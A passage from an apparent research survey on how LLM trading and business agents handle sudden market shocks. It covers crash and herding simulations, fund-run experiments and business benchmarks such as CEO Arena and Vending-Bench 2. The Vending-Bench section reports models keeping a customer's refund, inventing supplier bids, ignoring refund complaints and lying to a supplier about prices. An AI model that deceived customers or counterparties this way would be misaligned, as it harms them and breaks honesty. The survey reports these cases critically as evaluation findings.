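| FINSABER, random stocks | 24.2% and 28.1% | 35.1% |
| FINSABER, stocks that had risen most | 23.3% and 20.7% | 32.6% |
| *StockBench* | 11.2% to 14.9% | 15.2% |

In each FINSABER row, the first figure is for FinMem and the second for FinAgent. Both are averages over many stocks and years. Li and colleagues also describe cases that support their view, such as a FinMem run in 2008 that lost almost 75% on shares of Deere while the index fell about 50%. But a single stock often falls further than the index, so the fair comparison is between the FinMem run and simply holding Deere.

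Lower market exposure could explain the smaller drawdowns in both tests. *StockBench* agents start with all their money in cash, while the passive investor is fully invested from the first day. An agent that owned the passive investor's stocks but kept 26% of its money in cash would have had a drawdown of about 11.2%, matching the best agent in the test, and one with 2% in cash would have matched the worst. Chen and colleagues do not report how much cash the agents held. Li and colleagues report betas of 0.20 to 0.76 for the FINSABER agents, so those agents also carried less market risk than the index over the whole period. They could still have held too much stock in the falling years, and daily figures for 2008 would show whether they did in that year.

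*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) calls the smaller drawdown of its agent-built portfolio "largely mechanical", because that portfolio held 44.9% in stocks and the comparison portfolio held 60%.

A separate comparison in *StockBench* doesn't fit this explanation. All the agents earned less than the passive investor from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and more from May to August, when it rose. Agents that only held extra cash would have done the reverse. They may have sold during the sharp fall in early April and missed part of the recovery later that month, which would resemble their behavior in 2020. They may instead have picked the wrong stocks.

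FINSABER's result for falling markets provides little evidence about sudden shocks. Li and colleagues count a year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20% between the year's first and last trading days. Only 2008 seems to meet that rule in their data. The index fell slightly less than 20% in 2022. It ended 2020 with a gain, so that year counts as "sideways" even though it contained one of the fastest crashes in history.

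Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *PortBench*, show that results can depend heavily on the period tested, even with the same models and harness. Ten newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, managed portfolios of stocks, bonds, commodities and other assets for three types of investor. In the 2020 crash and rebound, 77% of the 30 combinations of model and investor had a better Sharpe ratio than a portfolio split equally among all the assets, but none did in 2022. Wang's agents did relatively well in 2022, though the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wang's agents succeeded mainly by holding cash, which the Sharpe ratio doesn't reward, and the two tests also compare the agents with different portfolios.

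*PortBench* also shows that a calm period is a poor test of how an agent will handle a crash. With instructions for a balanced investor, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest drawdown of the ten models in the rising market of 2024 (6.6%) but the largest in the 2020 crash (22.2%).

Agent design is the hardest explanation to test. Li and colleagues ran FinAgent with its setting for an "aggressive trader", so some of its aggression may come from its instructions. FinMem spent five to nine times as much of its money on commissions as FinAgent did, although both used the same model. Both agents traded one stock at a time, while the *StockBench* agents managed a whole portfolio. These differences probably matter, but *StockBench* also used different models and years. To separate the effects, researchers could run FinAgent and a simple portfolio agent on the same model through 2008, 2020 and 2022,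 and record each agent's cash every day.

### Practicing on a simulated crash

Agents might handle crashes better if they could try out their options first. Lu and colleagues tested this in *CrashGym*, where an agent chooses between two remedies before a simulated crash. Without experiments, the agent sees only a description of how crashes can spread and figures from a calm run of the market. With experiments, it can first try each remedy in a crash on a copy of the market.

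Experimenting on a copy of the market cut GPT-5.6 Luna's average regret by more than half (95% interval for the reduction, 1.0 to 9.5 points). Luna made fewer wrong choices, and the average wrong choice lost about 17 points instead of 24. A less exact copy also worked. When Lu and colleagues left out the way traders gradually change their strategies, Luna made four wrong choices, compared with 11 with the fuller copy, though that difference could be chance.

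Luna is the only model with a complete record in this study, because technical failures and empty replies left gaps in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. An earlier, exploratory round on other simulated markets covered four models:

| Model | Regret without experiments | Regret with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.7 | 4.6 |
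| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 |

All four models did better with experiments, although Luna's improvement in this round could be due to chance. Without experiments, Terra chose the better remedy only 18 times out of 48, fewer than the 24 expected from random guessing. Its general ideas about crashes apparently didn't help in these markets, and the experiments largely corrected them.

The agents didn't need much skill at designing experiments. They chose from a menu of only three, one of which compared the market with itself, and each agent could run up to eight experiments. Luna ran between four and seven, enough to try all three. *CrashGym* therefore measures whether an agent can use evidence about a crash more than whether it knows what evidence to look for.

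The agent in *CrashGym* also acts more like a regulator than an investor, since it never trades or loses its own money. A similar test for a trading agent would let it try holding several levels of cash in simulated crashes, some with a quick rebound and some without, before it entered a market like that of February 2020.

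## When many agents react to the same shock

An agent that sells in a crash lowers the price at which everyone else can sell. One small investor's sale has little effect, but if thousands of agents run on the same few models and read the same news, they may all sell within minutes. Their combined sales can deepen the crash for everyone, even if selling would have protected any one of them acting alone.

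### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose 1,000 agents each own 300 shares of a $100 stock, and every 60,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. Each agent sells all its shares once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The limit is 3% for 200 agents, 4% for another 200, and so on up to 7%.

An outside investor now sells enough to push the price down to $97. The agents with a 3% limit sell their 60,000 shares, and the price falls to $96. The agents with a 4% limit then sell too, and this continues until every agent has sold and the price is $92. The outside investor caused a fall of 3%, and the agents added another five percentage points.

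Each agent's rule is sensible for an agent on its own. Its sale lowers the price by only half a cent, and it avoids further losses if the fall continues. More generally, if every 1% fall makes agents sell enough to lower the price by another k%, and k is below 1, then:

Total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, an initial 3% fall grows to 6% in total. In the example k is 1, so the fall stops only when the agents have nothing left to sell. Buyers who think the stock is cheap make k smaller.

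Agents can also cause a price crash without this feedback. If they all sell in response to the same headline, the price falls because their orders arrive together, even if none of them looks at the price.

### How three models reacted

Two researchers at Texas A&M University studied both possibilities in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026). They first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations, asking about each situation three times. The situations differed in the stock, its price change over the last five minutes (from −6% to +6%) and whether the agent had just bought the shares or was losing 3% on them. Half included an unconfirmed report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

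| Model | Sold after the headline | Reaction to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold 89% of the time after a 6% fall if it was losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought up to 67% of the time after a fall if it had just bought; sold up to 33% of the time if it was losing money |

After the headline, the models that sold got rid of all or nearly all their shares. The figures for price changes are rough because each comes from only nine answers.

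These results suggest that Luna could start a crash but not amplify one, while DeepSeek could do both. However, Luna's failure to react to prices probably depends on the harness, since it sold during the 2020 crash in rta-bench-1.

### From 9.2% to 17.3%

The researchers then put up to 800 agents that followed these measured reactions into a simulated market for one hour. The market has a single stock, which is always worth $100. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so steady selling lowers the price until their purchases match it:

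Fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

In the largest shock, an outside investor sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of about $9.20, and the simulation without agents also gives 9.2%, roughly the size of the "flash crash" that hit American stocks in May 2010. A smaller outside sale spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The table shows the average deepest fall over 50 seeds:

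| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Smaller outside sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Larger outside sale | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The runs with and without agents were matched, so the differences come from the agents. DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the size of the larger crash. They also left their own investors 6.9% behind people who simply held the stock.

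Selling after a fall is always a mistake in this market, because the stock is still worth $100 and the price recovers. The researchers therefore simulated true bad news that permanently cut the stock's value by 8%. With 400 agents, the price fell 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, depending on the model. The agents' investors again did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than people who held the stock.

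The DeepSeek result for the larger crash held up fairly well when the researchers resampled the nine answers behind each reaction, with most estimates between 15.8% and 18.1%. The Gemini results are much less certain. In another check, Luna made a fresh decision for each agent after the headline, and the market crashed in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers did not run this check on DeepSeek's selling after price falls, the behavior that deepened the outside crash.

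### Depth, numbers and timing

More agents made the larger crash worse. The average fall was 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800.

A market is deep if it can absorb large sales without a big change in price. When the researchers halved the buying by other traders, the larger sale alone lowered the price by 18.4%, and 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 31.6%. When they doubled the buying, the price fell by 4.6% without the agents and 8.6% with them. The agents made the fall 1.7 to 1.9 times as large at all three depths. But in the deepest market, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 1.3% without the agents and 2.2% with them, so a modest sale caused a crash only where the market was thin.

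After the headline, 300 agents were enough to cause a fall of at least 5% in every run. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500. The original market resembles a thinly traded stock, in which selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. If the number of agents needed kept rising in proportion to depth, a crash in a stock 100 times as deep would take about 30,000 agents that all owned it, but the tests went only up to ten times the original depth.

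Each agent decides once every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system takes to make a decision. Their turns are staggered, so they don't all sell in the same second, but they all respond to a headline within four minutes. The next table shows how the larger crash changes under other assumptions. Without agents, the fall is 9.2% in every case.

| Change to the simulation | Fall with 400 agents |
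|---|---|
| None (all DeepSeek, one decision every four minutes) | 17.3% |
| One decision every minute | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of one to ten minutes | 13.3% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 11.2% |
| Equal numbers of DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna agents | 12.8% |

Faster agents make the crash much worse because they sell again before other traders have time to buy. Spreading out the agents' decisions helps, but it mostly raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash. When agents decided on separate cycles, 400 of them crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs, and 600 did so in 97%.

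Mixing the models helps partly because Luna agents ignore price falls, but different instructions can remove that advantage. When the researchers gave Luna agents five investor personalities, including a "momentum trader" who follows price trends, 400 of them deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

### Rules outside the model

American exchanges pause trading in a large stock for five minutes if its price stays at a limit 5% above or below its recent average for 15 seconds. Even with this pause in the simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.9%. In runs with 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started after the headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the recent average fell along with the price.

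The researchers then added two rules that work without calling the language model. A *fast path* freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. *Hard limits* cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. Together, the two rules brought the fall back to 9.2%, with or without the exchange's pause. They can't reduce it further because the outside investor causes the remaining fall.

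The hard limit stops the agent from trading but does not sell its shares. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, as in the opening example. A stop-loss may still suit a single investor, but its effect on one account does not show what happens when hundreds of accounts use it in the same stock.

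These rules have drawbacks. In an hour without a shock, the fast path froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. In a decline that lasts for months, an agent barred from trading after losing 3% would keep holding the stock as it fell unless its owner stepped in. A one-hour simulation is too short to measure that effect.

### Withdrawals from a fund

Investors in a fund can face the same problem without a falling market price. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay this, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which leaves less for everyone else. If W investors withdraw, each of the others receives:

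Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors do. An investor who expects more than 20 others to withdraw should withdraw too, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stayed.

The team compared two kinds of artificial investor. One was DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025, which read the rules and decided once. The other used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each Q-learner played 500,000 rounds and kept separate estimates of the value of staying and of withdrawing. After each round, it moved the estimate for the choice it had just made 10% of the way toward the payoff it received.

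The learners and the DeepSeek investors both withdrew from weak funds and stayed in strong ones. For funds in between, the learners all settled on the same choice. The DeepSeek investors had identical instructions but formed different expectations of what the others would do, and their choices split. So copies of one model don't always act alike, at least when the best choice depends on guessing what others will choose.

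The team then added a risk of default. The fund now earned the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which gave the same average as the earlier return proportional to θ. This barely changed DeepSeek's decisions, but the learners began to withdraw even from strong funds. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws. Five defaults in a row would lower a learner's estimate from 1.6 to about 0.94, less than the 1 it gets by withdrawing. It would then usually withdraw, and so rarely find out that its estimate was too low. Psychologists call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too.

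The players in Horowitz and Plonsky's games made the opposite mistake and gave rare losses too little weight. One likely reason is that they saw the results of both options after every round, so they could keep learning about an option even while avoiding it.

Anand and colleagues attribute the difference between their two groups to the type of AI. But DeepSeek received the payoff formula and the probability of default, while the learners had to discover both from their own results. A language model that had to learn from its own losses might overreact as well. The experiment also has no sudden change in conditions, so it shows how investors respond to a known risk of default and to one another, rather than to a shock.

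### Do language models follow the herd?

Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2026) found much less herding among language models than among people in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset, but replaced the professionals with four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time.

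In one version, the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. The professionals followed their own hints in 51% of decisions and herded in about 6%. The models followed their hints in 97% and never herded.

Ignoring the earlier trades was partly a mistake. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its hint, so it valued the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. The earlier trades raised the correct values to 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance.

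These results are consistent with the crash simulation. Traders in the herding experiment get different hints, so relying on their own information makes them act differently from one another, while agents in the simulation all read the same headline, so relying on it makes them sell together. A group of 400 Luna agents crashed the market even though Luna ignored price changes entirely.

### Milder bubbles, with exceptions

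Experiments on bubbles also give some reason to expect calmer markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of a model trade an asset worth 14 and compared the results with 19 human markets. The average human price was typically about 21 away from the true value, compared with about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of six models, and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the models' strategies varied less than people's, which could be a disadvantage if they all make the same mistake.

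Later models gave more mixed results. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, with higher forecasts pushing the price up. They tested 15 models, each in markets made up only of its own copies. Five models produced bubbles, with prices above 300, while three stayed at or very near 60. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Human bubbles burst faster than most of the models' did. In the human markets, the price took 3.2 rounds to fall below half its peak, compared with 8.6 for Qwen3-14B.

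Six different models together produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs, although only two of them did so on their own. In 12% of runs, the bubble came after a fairly calm first half. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it gave up its forecast of 60 and followed the trend. This earned it more than the Qwen agents but made the market less stable, with bubbles forming and bursting faster.

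In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models and found that changing the prompt could enlarge or shrink bubbles. Their agents tended to hold losing investments and sell winning ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash sold when it was losing money. Holding losing investments would dampen a crash, so the DeepSeek result may not apply to other models or prompts. None of these bubble experiments includes an outside shock, so they show how the traders' own behavior makes prices rise and fall.

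### What might happen in real markets

The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could cause a market meltdown, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with data from live trading. *Agentic Trading*, a May 2026 survey, describes simultaneous selling and flash crashes as plausible but finds no large-scale studies of the combined effect of many agents on a market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey, reports that none of the studies it reviewed had measured herding among agents in live markets.

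The crash simulation supports the narrower prediction that agents can deepen a crash if enough of them own the same stock, sell their whole positions and decide within a few minutes of one another. It is unknown whether real agents meet these conditions. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, and 1,500 agents would be less than 1% of them. But those 1,500 would all have to own the same fairly thinly traded stock and react in much the same way.

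Real markets could be safer or more dangerous than the simulated one. Many real stocks trade in far deeper markets, and American brokers must already block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. But the simulation's other traders keep buying however far the price falls, while real buyers may stop in a panic. Brokers could test whether agents act more alike than people by comparing how many of their agent accounts and how many of their ordinary accounts sell a stock within five minutes of bad news.

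## Do newer models handle shocks better?

GPT-4o, the model that was fired in the Cambridge car game, dates from 2024. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, but nobody appears to have published a retest of the game with any of them. Cambridge Judge Business School's report that AI falters when unpredictable disruptions come is therefore still based on GPT-4o alone. Evidence about newer models has to come from other simulations, few of which include a rare shock.

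### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether models have improved, a tester has to change only the model and keep the same company, seeds, harness and shock. Futurism described Claude Opus 4.6's success with a simulated vending machine as a major improvement. It was comparing the model with an AI agent that had run a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices about half a year earlier and lost its money on purchases such as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Running a real kiosk is a different task from running a simulated vending machine, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models improved.

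Each model also needs matched runs without the shock. If a new model has five times as much money as an old one after a slump, it may already have had five times as much before the slump.

Three runs per model are far too few to tell whether a newer model handles shocks better. If the old model goes bankrupt in 50% of shocks and the new one in 20%, the new model will have fewer bankruptcies in a three-run comparison only about 65% of the time. A tester needs about 40 runs with a shock for each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

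A model's name may not identify it precisely, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. Allen and McDonald used dated versions where developers offered them and recorded the test dates for the rest. Newer models' training data may also include more material about an old test. When Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain their battery simulation, Back Bay Battery, and how to win it, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. When they asked about "EnergyCo", the invented name they used in the tests, no model gave useful advice.

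### Falling scores in Back Bay Battery

Back Bay Battery is a business-school exercise in which the player runs a battery maker for up to eight years. Each year the player sets a price and a sales forecast for an established battery and for a new technology, the supercapacitor, and divides a research budget among five kinds of improvement to each product. The established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first. Research on the supercapacitor usually earns nothing for several years, but sales can grow very fast once the technology is good enough.

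Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the supercapacitor's revenue in the final year. They scaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three. They tested 34 models, 21 of them proprietary, and compared them with 249 business students who had played between 2018 and 2025.

Among the proprietary models, scores rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo until the first half of 2025. The best was o3-mini, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which beat the students' average. GPT-4o beat it too, so a model's result in one business game may predict little about its result in another. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all did worse than both the earlier models and the students. *BBB Benchmark*, the project's results page, also describes a "recent regression" by the latest models. The open-source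 models scored lower overall and showed no clear decline.

The newer models earned high profits but invested little in the supercapacitor. GPT-5 explained one decision with "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the invented name for the supercapacitor). Allen and McDonald interpret this as a bias toward the existing business. A company that does this can profit for years, but it typically ends the game weaker than it began.

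Whether this was a mistake depends partly on the goal. The instructions called for decisions "for the upcoming year" but didn't specify whether to pursue profit or growth. Two of the three measures reward growth, and those two were correlated in the models' runs (0.76), so a model that chose profit was at a disadvantage.

The test also uses only one scenario, in which the same decisions always produce the same results and the supercapacitor can always succeed. If similar technologies failed in most markets, a cautious model would do better overall but still lose this game. The students had an advantage because their course covered this kind of disruption.

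The trend reversed when Allen and McDonald told the models to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. Newer models then generally scored higher. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than under the original instructions, but o3-mini spent too much on the new technology and lost its job much earlier, and the average score fell. The original decline therefore partly reflects how models interpret an open-ended request.

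### Dismissal and the downturn in year 4

In the standard version of the game, a player loses the job if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they fall more than 20% short in more than three years, or if the company loses money three years in a row. The game also caps research spending at 3% of forecast sales, so a player who forecasts $200 million can spend up to $6 million on research. A higher forecast therefore allows more investment but makes dismissal more likely.

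Early dismissals explain part of the newer models' low revenue. In an easier version without dismissal, GPT-5.2 came first, while o3-mini did noticeably worse. Allen and McDonald explain that o3-mini had often succeeded in the standard version because its cautious pricing helped it keep the job, not because it invested heavily in the supercapacitor. Most other recent models still earned high profits but little from the new technology. But GPT-5.2 was one of the newest models in the study, so its first place weakens the claim that newer models are worse strategists.

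The game does contain a downturn around year 4, when foreign competitors push down prices and the established battery's sales fall. Good management can soften the fall but can't prevent it. A player who forecasts steady sales could miss the target by enough to lose the job.

This downturn isn't a rare shock, though, because it arrives in every run at about the same time. The player also sees earlier signs that the old technology will become obsolete. The main challenge is to give up some profit now for an uncertain payoff later. A model that refuses to invest in year 1 makes its main mistake three years before sales fall. Back Bay Battery therefore measures strategy under uncertainty more than how a model responds to sudden change.

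Allen and McDonald's records of how long each run lasted could still help show how the models responded to the downturn. If dismissals were much more common in the year of the downturn than in earlier years, many models probably failed to anticipate the fall in sales. Running a version of the game without the downturn would be a stronger test.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in CEO Arena

*CEO Arena*, the market simulation from September 2026, gives a more favorable picture of recent models and meets more of the requirements for a fair comparison. Yan and colleagues first had all eight models compete in one market, on each of three seeds. They then reran each market eight times on the same seed, each time replacing a different model with Rule CEO, the program that follows a fixed policy, in the same company. This gave 27 markets in total.

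The table shows each agent's average result over 24 runs. The third column compares each model with Rule CEO in the same company, averaged over the three seeds.

| Agent | Average result | Difference from Rule CEO | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$116,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | +$132,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$23,000 | 0 |
| Rule CEO | −$47,000 | | 0 |
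| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | +$14,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | −$53,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$55,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$460,000 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra made money in all 24 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 23. Both beat Rule CEO on every seed. But zero bankruptcies in 24 runs is consistent with a true bankruptcy rate of up to about 12%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the 24 runs share three seeds.

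The results are less informative about change over time, because the models are too close in age to show a long-term trend. Only Astra and Sol come from successive generations of one company's products, and which did better depends on the measure. Astra had the higher average result, while Sol gained more over Rule CEO. Doubao Seed 1.8 came last and may be the oldest of the eight, since one of its version names suggests a date of December 2025.

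### Does CEO Arena contain shocks?

Demand in *CEO Arena* moves among four phases, each of which lasts 60 days on average. The phases change how many purchases customers might make and which customers are in the market. The published formulas give these daily averages, before seasonal swings:

| Phase | All possible purchases | Premium customers' share of them |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 690 | 150 |
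| Price pressure | 621 | 85 |
| Quality growth | 759 | 227 |
| Delivery peak | 932 | 203 |

Total demand never falls more than 10% below its balanced level, though a switch from a delivery peak to price pressure cuts it by a third. A company that depends on premium customers is more exposed, because a switch from quality growth to price pressure cuts its potential purchases by more than 60% overnight. A company that sells to everyone has some protection, because the same switch raises potential purchases by price-conscious customers from 208 to 292.

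These sudden changes last for weeks, so they resemble small regime changes, but they aren't rare. A switch from quality growth to price pressure happens about 0.6 times per 500-day run on average. Every market on the same seed has the same sequence of phases, so the main results cover only three sequences.

None of these changes seriously threatened a cautious company. Each company started with $500,000, enough to cover basic overhead for 1,250 days, more than twice the length of the simulation. Rule CEO's cash never fell below about $427,000 in its 24 runs. An agent could therefore avoid bankruptcy by spending carefully, even if it couldn't handle a crash.

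Yan and colleagues traced two bankruptcies in detail, and the agents' own spending caused both. On day 105 of one run, Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The company spent about $469,000 on stock the next day, had $57 left, and went bankrupt on day 110 with warehouses full of goods. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro set its daily development budget to $75,000 and its daily marketing budget to $63,450. The company had about $339,000 and went bankrupt within three days. The simulation records money in cents, so the agent may have confused cents with dollars, but that is a guess.

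Both cases look like rare outputs in ordinary situations. They are just as dangerous to an owner as a crash, and a spending limit in the harness would have prevented both. But they provide no evidence about how either model responds to a shock.

### Supplier failures in Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, includes surprises that are easier to recognize. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Some suppliers act dishonestly, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

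According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, GPT-5.2 made $3,591, Gemini 3 made $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182, but this was in a version of the test where models compete with one another, so its score isn't directly comparable.

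A failed delivery is a small shock, and an agent can prepare for it by keeping spare stock or a second supplier. But the final balance also depends on everything else the agent did during the year, so isolating the cost of failed deliveries would require matched runs with and without them.

An agent can also raise its balance by behaving badly. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic. The Decoder reports that *CEO-Bench* also criticizes Vending-Bench because the AI that plays the supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Higher balances may therefore partly reflect tougher or less honest negotiation rather than better planning for disruptions.

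Newer models don't always do better, either. Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that collects news about the company. The same model had the best run in *CEO-Bench*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* mostly discusses the model's conduct, such as lying to a supplier about a competitor's lower price, and doesn't suggest that failed deliveries caused the poor result.

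### Comparing the studies

There seem to be no results on sudden shocks yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the table covers earlier models. It includes tests from previous sections that compared several models, even where age and capability don't match exactly.

| Study | Models | Direction of change | Did it isolate a shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and McDonald, Back Bay Battery | 34, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 | Better until early 2025, then worse | No. The same downturn comes in every run |
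| Yan and colleagues, *CEO Arena* | 8, mostly from 2026 | Unclear. OpenAI's two models lead | No. Demand changes are fairly mild |
| Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 | Includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly better, with exceptions | No. One balance covers the whole year |
| Lee and colleagues, May forecasts | 29, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 | Worse at long range by CRPS, better by Brier score | Partly. The artificial series had planned breaks |
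| Lee and colleagues, November forecasts | 24, including Claude Fable | Better | No |
| EnterpriseArena | 11, including GPT-5.4 | No clear link with size | No |
| *CEO-Bench* | 16, including Claude Fable 5 | Higher profits, but still many bankruptcies | No |
| Ye, tool changes | 4 main models, including GPT-5.5 | Better after an early change, mostly no difference after a late one | Yes, but the stakes were low |
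| Lu and colleagues, *CrashGym* | GPT-5.5 and three GPT-5.6 models | Mixed | Yes, but for a single decision before the crash |

Two studies isolate a sudden change, but they test only small parts of the problem. In *CrashGym*, GPT-5.5 made better choices after experimenting than two of the three GPT-5.6 models, so the newer models didn't always decide better. The GPT-5.6 models may differ in size, which complicates the comparison.

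### The case for improvement

Some recent models adjust when business weakens. In one *CEO Arena* run, GPT-6 Astra detected that it had more capacity than its customers needed, and on day 147 it reduced capacity and cut the stock target for its most expensive product from 400 units to 80. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded, then reduced capacity twice when some of it was no longer in use. Yan and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, but both models' accounts fit the same pattern over many runs.

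More capable models also did better on some of the separate skills. GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four main models in Ye's test, coped best with the early tool change. In the November forecasting tests, more capable models overestimated rare events by a smaller margin. An agent with better estimates can hold a more suitable buffer if it uses those estimates.

Ordinary business skill can help an agent through a shock even if it responds to the shock no better than other agents do. An agent that earns more in good years may enter a slump with more cash.

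Newer models may also be easier to correct. In Ye's test, only the two most capable models improved much when told to switch tools after a failure. If this holds for business decisions, an owner could set a minimum cash reserve and expect a strong model to keep to it, as GPT-5.6 Luna broadly did in Wang's trading experiments.

### The case for persistence

A model that survives one simulation may not survive another. GPT-5.6 Sol never went bankrupt in 24 *CEO Arena* runs, but it did in two of its three *CEO-Bench* runs. The sudden jumps by competitors in *CEO-Bench* may be one reason, but the two simulations also have different harnesses and costs. Still, Sol's survival in *CEO Arena*'s milder market is weak evidence that it would survive a severe slump.

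The advantage of more capable models in Ye's test was also fragile, since it mostly disappeared when the change came later. The inverse scaling in the May forecasting tests may be a smaller problem for an agent that has information about its business, because telling models what they were forecasting often weakened the effect. But an agent in a young market may have little information beyond a steep sales curve.

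A newer model can seem to handle shocks better only because it is more cautious. In Wang's replay of 2022, Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than the older Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly because it held almost entirely cash, and it earned much less than the older model in 2020 and 2026. Its 2022 result doesn't show that it is better at recognizing a crash or deciding when to buy again.

The evidence that newer models handle shocks better is therefore stronger for slow declines than for sudden collapses. An agent that checks its sales every week can reduce stock and capacity as demand weakens. In a sudden collapse, its survival depends much more on the cash and commitments it already has. None of these studies shows that newer models build larger buffers because they expect a rare event.

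*CEO Arena* could test this with fairly small changes. Its market phases have their own random sequence, so researchers could add a rare phase in which demand falls by 70%. They could run GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same company on the same seeds, with and without the new phase. Rule CEO keeps most of its starting cash and has low costs, so it would probably survive and could be the baseline.
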